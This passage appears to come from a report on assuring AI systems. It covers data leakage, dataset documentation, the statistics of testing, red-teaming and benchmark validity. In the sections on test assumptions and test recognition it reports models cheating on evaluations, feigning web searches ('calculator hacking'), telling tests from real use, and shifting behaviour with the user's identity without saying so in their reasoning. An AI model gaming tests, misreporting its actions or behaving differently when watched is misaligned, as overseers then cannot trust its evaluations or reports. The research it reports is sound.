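If a patient's diagnosis is the same in all ten scans, the model can score well by recognising the patient. Suppose it diagnoses 80% of new patients correctly, but recognises 60% of the test patients from their ribs or an old fracture and gets all of those right. Its measured accuracy will be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%, but its accuracy on the hospital's new patients will be 80%.

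The engineer can fix this by splitting the data by patient. She assigns 800 patients to training and 200 to testing, keeps all ten scans of each patient together, and confirms that no patient number appears on both lists. The test set still has 2,000 scans, though they provide less information than scans from 2,000 different people would. She must also split the data before any step that creates new examples from old ones. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, published in 2025, describes a program that generates extra samples of a rare class from the whole data set before splitting it, which leaks information from the test data into training.

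In November 2026, Li and Oluwadare (2026) published a similar experiment on real scans, *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*. They used 3,064 brain images from 233 patients and found no exact duplicates. They trained four types of network, first splitting the data by patient and then by image. Splitting by image raised balanced accuracy, the share of each tumour type classified correctly, averaged across types, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. For one network it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, which cut the reported error rate by about 70%.

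Li and Oluwadare then tested whether the networks were recognising patients. They kept the test images fixed and added to the training set either other scans of the test patients or scans of different patients with the same tumour type. Only one of their five planned comparisons gave a statistically significant difference, and they could not separate the effect of a patient's identity from that of shared anatomy or scanner settings. The cause matters little to a hospital, because a score on patients who were also in the training set is the wrong evidence for how a network will perform on new ones. A more practical worry is that the repair depends on correct patient numbers. The original hospital records were unavailable, and some of the 233 numbers differ only by a final letter, so a few patients might have two numbers.

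Leakage can have a much larger effect than this. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, studied the diagnosis of neurological diseases from brain scans. According to a 2025 review, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, their accuracy on one data set was 94% when they split the data by slice and 66% when they split it by person. One plausible reason for the larger gap is that a tumour is usually visible in a single slice, while the signs of Alzheimer's disease are subtle, so a model has more to gain from recognising the person.

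Leakage can remain even when removing duplicates barely changes a model's score, as Vangala and colleagues show. In the most popular public collection of brain tumour scans, 28.8% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set. Removing them changed balanced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across nine types of network. But among the test images that the researchers could trace to a patient, 95.5% shared that patient with the training set, and removing copies doesn't fix that. The collection also combined images from several sources with different proportions of healthy people. As a result, a simple program could distinguish tumour from no tumour with 95.9% balanced accuracy using only facts such as file size and image dimensions. The networks weren't given those facts, but the pixels may contain other traces of the source. Any team could check for this kind of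 problem in minutes by trying to predict the label from information with no medical content.

### Leakage in published research

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathers 22 reviews in which researchers documented errors in their own fields. The reviews cover 17 fields and 294 affected studies, and leakage appeared in every field. The paper sorts leakage into eight types under three headings: training and test data that are not properly separate, inputs the model should not have, and test data that don't match the claim. The second heading includes a model that predicts high blood pressure from a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs, and a triage tool that has learned to recognise chest drains.

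The third heading suggests a general rule that test data should be new in the same way as the cases the claim covers. The triage tool's claim is about new patients at five named hospitals, so the team splits the data by patient. If the company wants to sell the tool to a sixth hospital, it should hold back all the data from one hospital for testing. If the claim is about next year, the test data should come from a later period than the training data.

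Kapoor and Narayanan also measured how leakage affected the conclusions of research on predicting civil war. They found 12 papers that separated training from test data and shared complete data and code. Four of the 12 reported that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and those same four contained leakage. Correcting the leakage removed the advantage in three of them. In the fourth, the advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

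Kapoor and Narayanan looked for fields where somebody had already reported problems, so their count of 294 affected papers does not show how common the problems are. They call it a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

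Later reviews disagree about whether practice has improved. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, from August 2026, screened 95 articles on diagnosing schizophrenia from recordings of brain activity. The median best accuracy was 97% for methods with leakage and 86% for those without. These are different studies, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. An April 2026 review, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, but it relied on what the studies reported, a method that misses errors in code. In another review from August 2026, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, about 31% of the studies cut scans into slices or patches, and few of those reported splitting the data by person. Reporting has probably become more careful in some fields,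 but it's hard to conclude that leakage is now rare.

### What datasheets record

Someone who receives a data set can't split it by patient unless the patient numbers come with it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every data set come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. The data set's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how others should use and maintain it. One question is whether the relationships between items are explicit, and users would learn from a good answer that ten scans belong to one person.

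Many data sets lack this information. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin looked at the download pages of 100 popular data sets, 25 from each of four public repositories. Very few pages had more than half of the recommended information.

| Part of the documentation | Information sought | Data sets that gave it |
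|---|---|---|
| Composition | Recommended division into training and test sets | 31% |
| Collection | How the creators obtained the data | 53% |
| Collection | When they collected the data | 19% |
| Preparation | How they sampled, cleaned and labelled the data | 39% |
| Uses | Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95% |
| Uses | Tasks for which the data are unsuitable | 2% |
| Maintenance | A list of known errors | 0% |

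Rondina and colleagues did not look for details in the accompanying research papers, so some of this information may exist elsewhere. They also checked only whether a statement was present, not whether it was true.

A datasheet may be inaccurate, and Gebru and colleagues write that they do not intend datasheets as proof of what a data set contains. If a datasheet states that two radiologists labelled every image, a buyer knows what to ask for, but needs the labelling records or a freshly labelled sample to confirm the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the same limit in their 21-question form on leakage. Nobody can check the answers without the code and data, and wrong answers may give false reassurance.

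Gebru and colleagues also do not intend datasheets to track provenance, the history of where data came from and how people changed them. Tracking provenance requires a continuous record, which public data sets easily lose. Vangala and colleagues examined brain tumour collections that had been copied from older releases without the patient numbers. One collection contained 82.9% of another, so researchers who tested a model on both as separate data sets had mostly tested it on the same images twice.

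### Early faults that surface late

Poor records are harmful because data faults can take years to show. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa in 2020, all working in areas such as health, farming or road safety. The researchers asked about "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes later problems. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

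The most common cause, which affected 54.7%, was messy physical conditions. Developers used clean images to train models that detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when small specks of dust appeared. Cascades of this type took up to two or three years to emerge, almost always after deployment. Lack of expertise in the subject caused problems for 43.4%. One team predicted where poachers would strike, and discovered that its data left out most past attacks only when wildlife patrollers objected. Poor documentation between organisations affected 20.8%.

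These figures come from interviewees' own accounts, and Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks, so 92% is not an estimate for the whole industry. The study is better evidence of how the faults arise. Many developers said that employers and journals reward work on models much more than work on data, and few had been trained to collect data. Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that earlier checks could have prevented most cascades.

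The 2026 interviews suggest that even experienced, well-funded teams have this problem. Gopinath and colleagues spoke mostly to people in well-established development teams, who described faults passing from stage to stage. One of them said that "any data without lineage is not trustable", where "lineage" means provenance.

### Web-scale, synthetic and undisclosed data

All the checks so far assume that somebody can examine the data and knows what they are for. Developers of large general-purpose models train them on text and images from across the internet, and no team can read it all. Inspecting a random sample can find common faults but will usually miss rare ones. If one document in a million is a planted attack, a billion documents contain a thousand of them, and a random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including one. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on automatic filters,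 which brings back the problem of models judging data like their own. Splitting the data into training and test sets is also harder, because the web has no equivalent of a patient number, and test questions can appear in the training data.

At this scale, checking the data also means checking whether they can be used legally. One interviewee who builds such models accepts only content with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, but told Gopinath and colleagues that it is impossible to know which data are legal, and that this can paralyse the work. Another pointed out that deleting a person's record does not remove its influence on a model that has already learned from it. Provenance records help with these problems only if they exist before training starts.

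The origin of synthetic data is known, but the data may not resemble the real world. An interviewee explained that if a program generates thousands of examples from a few real ones, the new examples cluster around the originals. The data set looks large but contains little information about the difficult cases on the boundary between two classes. For the triage tool, 5,000 artificial X-rays based on 20 patients would still represent about 20 patients, and all the images derived from one patient would have to stay on the same side of the split. Ashmore and colleagues want evidence that the simulation is accurate, and cite cases in which bugs in a simulator affected a learning system. Teams can reasonably be less strict about synthetic data in training than in the final test, where real examples are much stronger evidence. One interviewee described setting different thresholds for training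 and testing.

When a developer does not disclose its training data, an outsider can't check any of the four properties directly but can still test the finished model on data the developer has never had. A hospital could rule out most leakage by testing the model on its own recent X-rays, provided it has not shared them with the developer. This test would not show whether the developer's data contained a backdoor or lacked a kind of patient the hospital rarely sees. The hospital has to rely on the developer's word, or on an auditor with access to the data, for those questions.

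## Testing: what a given number of tests can establish

A hospital that wants to test the triage tool on its own recent X-rays has to decide how many to use. The number depends on how low a failure rate the hospital wants to demonstrate and how confident it wants to be. The hospital can calculate it with basic probability, but the calculation relies on assumptions that AI systems often violate.

### From a requirement to a test

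The clinicians required the tool to flag at least 95% of collapsed lungs. To test this, the team has to say what a single test is, where the tests come from, what counts as a failure and who judges it. Here a test could be one X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung, drawn at random from the past year at the five hospitals. The tool fails if it leaves the image in the ordinary queue. Two radiologists decide whether the lung had collapsed, using a CT scan where one exists.

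Testers should work from the specification, because tests based on the finished product can repeat its mistakes. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compares the two approaches for programs that language models wrote, tested and repaired. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex, half of the first attempts contained bugs. The final success rate was 72% when the model chose its tests freely and 100% when it derived them from the specification. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 72% and 92%.

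### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system fails on a randomly chosen case with probability p. It passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 cases will pass 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is hardly evidence against that failure rate. The same system will pass 3,000 tests in a row only about 5% of the time.

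By convention, testers rule out a failure rate at 95% confidence if a system that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the clean run:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works for small p because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For p = 0.001, the exact answer is 2,995 clean tests.

If some tests fail, the team adds up the probabilities of seeing that many failures or fewer and again requires the total to be at most 5%. Each failure raises the number of tests needed.

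| Failures seen | Tests to rule out 1 in 20 | Tests to rule out 1 in 100 | Tests to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The triage tool may miss at most 1 collapsed lung in 20, so 59 X-rays of collapsed lungs without a miss would be enough. But a tool that misses 4%, which meets the requirement, has only a 9% chance of getting through 59 without a miss. If the team used all 400 collapsed lungs from a year's X-rays, it could allow 12 misses, or 3%, and the 4% tool would still pass only about one time in five. A tool that misses 2% would pass about 94% of the time. Developers therefore need either a system considerably better than the requirement or a great many tests. The team must also fix the number of tests in advance. If it keeps adding X-rays until the result looks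 good, the chance of passing a tool that doesn't meet the requirement can exceed 5%.

Test coverage is the share of a set of items, such as the lines of a program or the branches at its decision points, that the tests have exercised. Teams learn very little about a neural network from code coverage, because every image passes through much the same code. They can measure coverage of situations instead. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the patient is over 80 or the machine is portable, give 1,024 combinations, and one test of each would expose any combination in which the tool always fails. But by the formula above, a single passed test rules out only failure rates of 95% or more for that combination.

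### Adding what the team already believed

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before testing, which a Bayesian calculation includes. If the team first treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean tests the probability that the rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^(n + 1). The team then needs 2,994 clean tests to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, one fewer than in the earlier calculation.

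For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the prior belief with two numbers, a and b, which work roughly like a failures already seen in b hours. After x failures in t₀ hours of testing, the expected failure rate is

(a + x) / (b + t₀).

Suppose experience with similar systems counts as much as observing one failure in 1,000 hours of testing. After another 4,000 hours without a failure, the expected failure rate falls to 1 in 5,000 hours. If one failure occurs in those 4,000 hours, the expected rate is 2 in 5,000 hours.

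For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours but only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. If it failed once in the first 1,000 hours, its chance of surviving the next 1,000 drops to 25%.

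### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Regulators commonly require systems on passenger aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is not excessive, since it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But an observer with no prior knowledge would, by their 50:50 rule, need to see a system run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance that it will run for another billion without failure.

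In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. The wait is much shorter for systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the wait is about 16 months. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing its inputs at that speed saves no time.

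Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem either, because the frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In experiments, combining two separately written programs improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures were independent, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the other. If failures were independent, two programs that each failed once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million.

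That leaves strong prior belief, which somebody has to justify. A company might point out that its development method has always produced reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far above one in a billion. They recommend designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on a claim of such high reliability. British nuclear guidelines did this by not allowing anyone to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms.

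Developers can test a language model much faster than a flight controller because they can run thousands of conversations at once. Three million conversations without a failure would rule out a failure rate of one in a million. But at that rate, a service handling a billion requests a day would still produce 1,000 failures a day.

### Where the assumptions break

The formula assumes that the tests have the same mix of cases as real use, which engineers call the operational profile. A difference in wording alone can break this assumption. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked 17 text models and 6 speech models whether they were AI systems. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. A thousand tests in one style of English would therefore give a precise result for that style rather than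 for the mix of styles in real use.

Past conversations are the best source of realistic tests for a chatbot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test set, which was made of prompts that had caused trouble before.

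The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that without these differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

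The formula also assumes that tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 X-rays come from 300 patients with ten images each, and the correlation between results for the same patient is 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 images provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. A test with no failures would then rule out failure rates above about 1 in 180, rather than above 1 in 1,000.

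Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A test with one answer per prompt can give a fair estimate of the average rate of harmful answers across prompts, but it can't show that any particular prompt is safe.

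Somebody must also judge each result correctly. If the judge notices only 80% of failures, the team needs 3,750 apparently clean tests instead of 3,000. If the judge wrongly reports a failure once in 100 cases, the team cannot confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000 without checking each reported failure by hand. An automatic "pass" may also mean that the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task as intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found such behaviour in all of the institute's capability tests.

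Finally, the system must stay the same. If engineers repair a fault that a test reveals, the earlier failure-free results are from a different system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a worse fault, and that the only apparent way to be confident it hasn't is another long run without failures. Retraining a model can change its answers to every kind of input, so earlier results are even weaker evidence about a retrained model than about a repaired system.

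### Models that pass the same tests

Training can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and identify it as a key reason models fail unexpectedly in real use. The models may differ only in their random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

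Suppose the triage team trains five models on the same data with different seeds, and all five flag 96% of collapsed lungs in the test. Most of the test patients already had a chest drain. Among patients without a drain, the best model might flag 95% and the worst only 80%, because the worst relies more on seeing the drain. The team can't tell from the test which model is better. The failure-rate formula is still correct for the mix of patients in the test, but that mix includes too few untreated patients to reveal the difference.

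D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests aimed at such differences. Testers can measure results separately for each subgroup, use deliberately altered data, or compare two inputs that differ in only one respect. Discover's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning* quotes them as calling good coverage of possible failures "a major challenge", since testers must think of a failure before they can design a test for it. Running the five models on new, unlabelled X-rays would help a little, because wherever they disagree about whether to flag an image, at least one is wrong.

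### Models that recognise a test or a user

A language model may also behave differently because something in the prompt suggests a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often revealed that a transcript was a test.

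A long run of clean tests could be almost worthless if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only 30 of 3,000 clean tests then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 30 clean tests can only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 10. Testers therefore can't make up for recognisable tests by running more of them, though nobody has shown that current models behave this way in general.

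The user's identity can matter too. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. These were divided equally among well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. In one task, the model had to choose an action in an ethical dilemma and then say how confident it was that it would act that way. Other tasks included estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers and handling borderline requests.

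On average, the differences were small. With well-known AI people, Claude's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It refused borderline requests about equally often. The effect was larger for some individuals, especially AI safety researchers. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell for 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

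A model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal the effect. An older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned recognising the user in 64% of its reasoning traces, while the newest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these scenarios. But many safety tests use invented names and companies, and their results may not hold for real people whom the model recognises.

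Experts disagree about how to test models that can recognise a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample models' behaviour when they don't detect that they are being watched (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Simulated deployment partly answers both, because it tests a model on real past conversations before release. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the rate at which the model showed signs of recognising a test differed by at most a factor of 2.6 between the simulation and real use. But past conversations don't contain the situations that a more capable model will create.

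### What simulation, proof and red-teaming add

Simulation lets a team test situations that would be dangerous, expensive or too rare to wait for. The digital bank Nubank uses it to screen AI customer-service agents, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed calls to other software and a badly configured server. A batch of 100 with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3%, so the screening can find common faults quickly but may miss rarer ones. The simulation uses stand-ins for any tools that could change a customer's account, so it doesn't test delays, stored data or side effects in the real systems.

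More realistic stand-ins are possible. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools that a coding agent calls, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses. They then showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%. The better-informed simulations looked real to this one model, but a more capable model might still notice a difference.

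Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof, so it can cover every input in a defined set. For the triage tool, engineers might prove that no change in brightness of up to 5% alters the tool's decision on any of 1,000 test images. No number of tests could establish that, because there are far too many possible changes. However, the proof doesn't cover the next patient's X-ray or show that the decisions on the original images were correct. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce errors in proofs. They saw a more basic difficulty in the formal description of the system and its surroundings that a proof relies on, because that description may be wrong. For the triage tool, part of the description is missing, because nobody has formally described what a collapsed lung looks like.

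Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A single success disproves a claim that the system never does something, and the details can help engineers repair it. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the number of successes doesn't give a failure rate, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. If 40 of 200 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean the system fails in 20% of ordinary conversations. An unsuccessful attempt is also hard to interpret, since the system may be safe or the testers may not have been imaginative enough. Red-teaming is most informative when the report says how skilled the attackers were, how long they had and what access they were given.

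### Estimating failures too rare to see

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Researchers have recently adapted several methods from statistics and engineering to estimate how often such rare failures occur in language models without running all the tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet done so. They take the ten riskiest prompts in a test set and fit a straight line relating a transformed version of each prompt's risk to the logarithm of how rare a prompt that risky is. By extending the line, they use test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time,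 and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones, and relying on ten prompts makes it sensitive to chance.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to make this kind of forecast more accurate. That could make a safety argument easier to check, but a model with predictable failures may still fail too often.

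Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each harmful answer to correct for the change. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model would be 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. On their test sets, the method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Outsiders who can't alter the model can't use this method. Each estimate also applies to only one prompt, and harmless-looking changes in wording sometimes shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

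Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of failure using only the model's replies. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, make small variations on them and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts in the last group cause a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They tested for extremely long answers and, on some models, endless repetition, with as few as 200 evaluations. Software can measure both automatically, which is much easier than judging whether an answer is deceptive or dangerous. The prompts were also strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary, not questions from real users. The researchers therefore offer the probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures will occur in use.

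## Benchmarks as evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone who has both can compare a new model's score with those of older models. Red-teaming rarely allows this, because attackers adapt to each system. An assurance case can therefore use a benchmark for repeatable comparison, although many benchmarks do not provide even that. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found large differences in quality. Most of them did not allow others to replicate the results easily.

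A claim about how a system will perform in use needs more argument than a claim about its benchmark score. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft replies to patients' questions about their medicines, and a model scores 80% on 500 multiple-choice questions from pharmacy exams. The score shows that the model answered 400 of those questions correctly on one occasion. To claim that at most one draft in 50 contains a dangerous error, the hospital would have to argue that the exam tests what the replies require, that the answer key is right, that the questions were not in the model's training data, that the test software resembles the hospital's, and that the score was not due to chance.

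### Whether the questions measure the property

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A pharmacy exam tests knowledge of drugs, but a good reply to a patient also depends on noticing when the patient has mentioned a symptom that needs urgent care. A model could improve on the exam without getting any better at noticing such symptoms.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27.0%, the creators chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain, which can distort the result.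 For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's high score on it does not predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

Only 53.4% of the reviewed papers gave any evidence of construct validity. This figure is approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

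*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested construct validity by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order, and they should agree with each other more than either agrees with a reasoning benchmark. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Among capability benchmarks, those labelled "reasoning" often agreed with those labelled "knowledge" as closely as benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject.

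BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that commercial developers report for a new model, but it ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A developer might therefore report progress on bias when its new model has only become better at reasoning.

Weak agreement between benchmarks that share a label means that an assurance case can't rely on a benchmark's name. It has to describe the questions and explain why they fit the claim. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, because "bias" covers several different things and Desai and colleagues assigned the shared labels themselves.

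### Answer keys and scoring rules

Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels in all ten of the test sets they examined, and an exam's answer key can contain errors too. If 25 of the 500 answers in a pharmacy exam's key are wrong, a pharmacist who answers every question correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 97% must have matched at least ten of the wrong answers, either because it makes the same mistakes or because it was exposed to the key.

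The scoring rule can also reject correct answers. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which would mark "twice a day" wrong if the answer key has "every 12 hours". About a fifth required answers in a structured format, so a correct answer could lose points for its punctuation. In 17.1%, a language model judged at least some answers. Such a judge can accept a paraphrase but also makes mistakes, so people need to regrade a sample of its decisions.

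### Whether the model had seen the questions

Contamination occurs when benchmark questions, or material close to them, leak into a model's training data. If the model had memorised a fifth of the pharmacy questions and could answer 75% of the rest, it would score 80%, which is five points too high.

Contamination can happen even if developers act in good faith, because they train on so much of the web. Reusing old questions makes it more likely, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. They cite a study of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, in which models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. They consider contamination the likely reason.

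A benchmark can lose value even if none of its questions leak into the training data. Developers keep the training methods that raise a popular score and drop those that don't, so over the years their methods come to suit that test. Searching the training data for copied questions won't reveal this, but new questions might if they differ enough from the old ones.

Benchmark creators can hold some questions back or generate new ones with a program. They can also put a "canary string" in their files, a unique piece of text that helps developers filter the files out of training data and helps testers detect whether a model has trained on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026).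 However, when testers send a hidden question to a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives a copy.

### How much the set-up changes the score

Testers run a model inside a harness, the software that presents the tasks, supplies any tools and controls what the model can remember between steps. The choice of harness can change a model's score considerably. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

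The cause is mostly memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

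The amount of reasoning that testers allow matters as well. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation that runs the benchmark gives results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

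A report that gave only the model's name and the benchmark's name could thus have contained any of these scores, from 17.5% to 99.9%.

The percentages measure how efficiently a player uses moves compared with a human baseline, not the share of games solved. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

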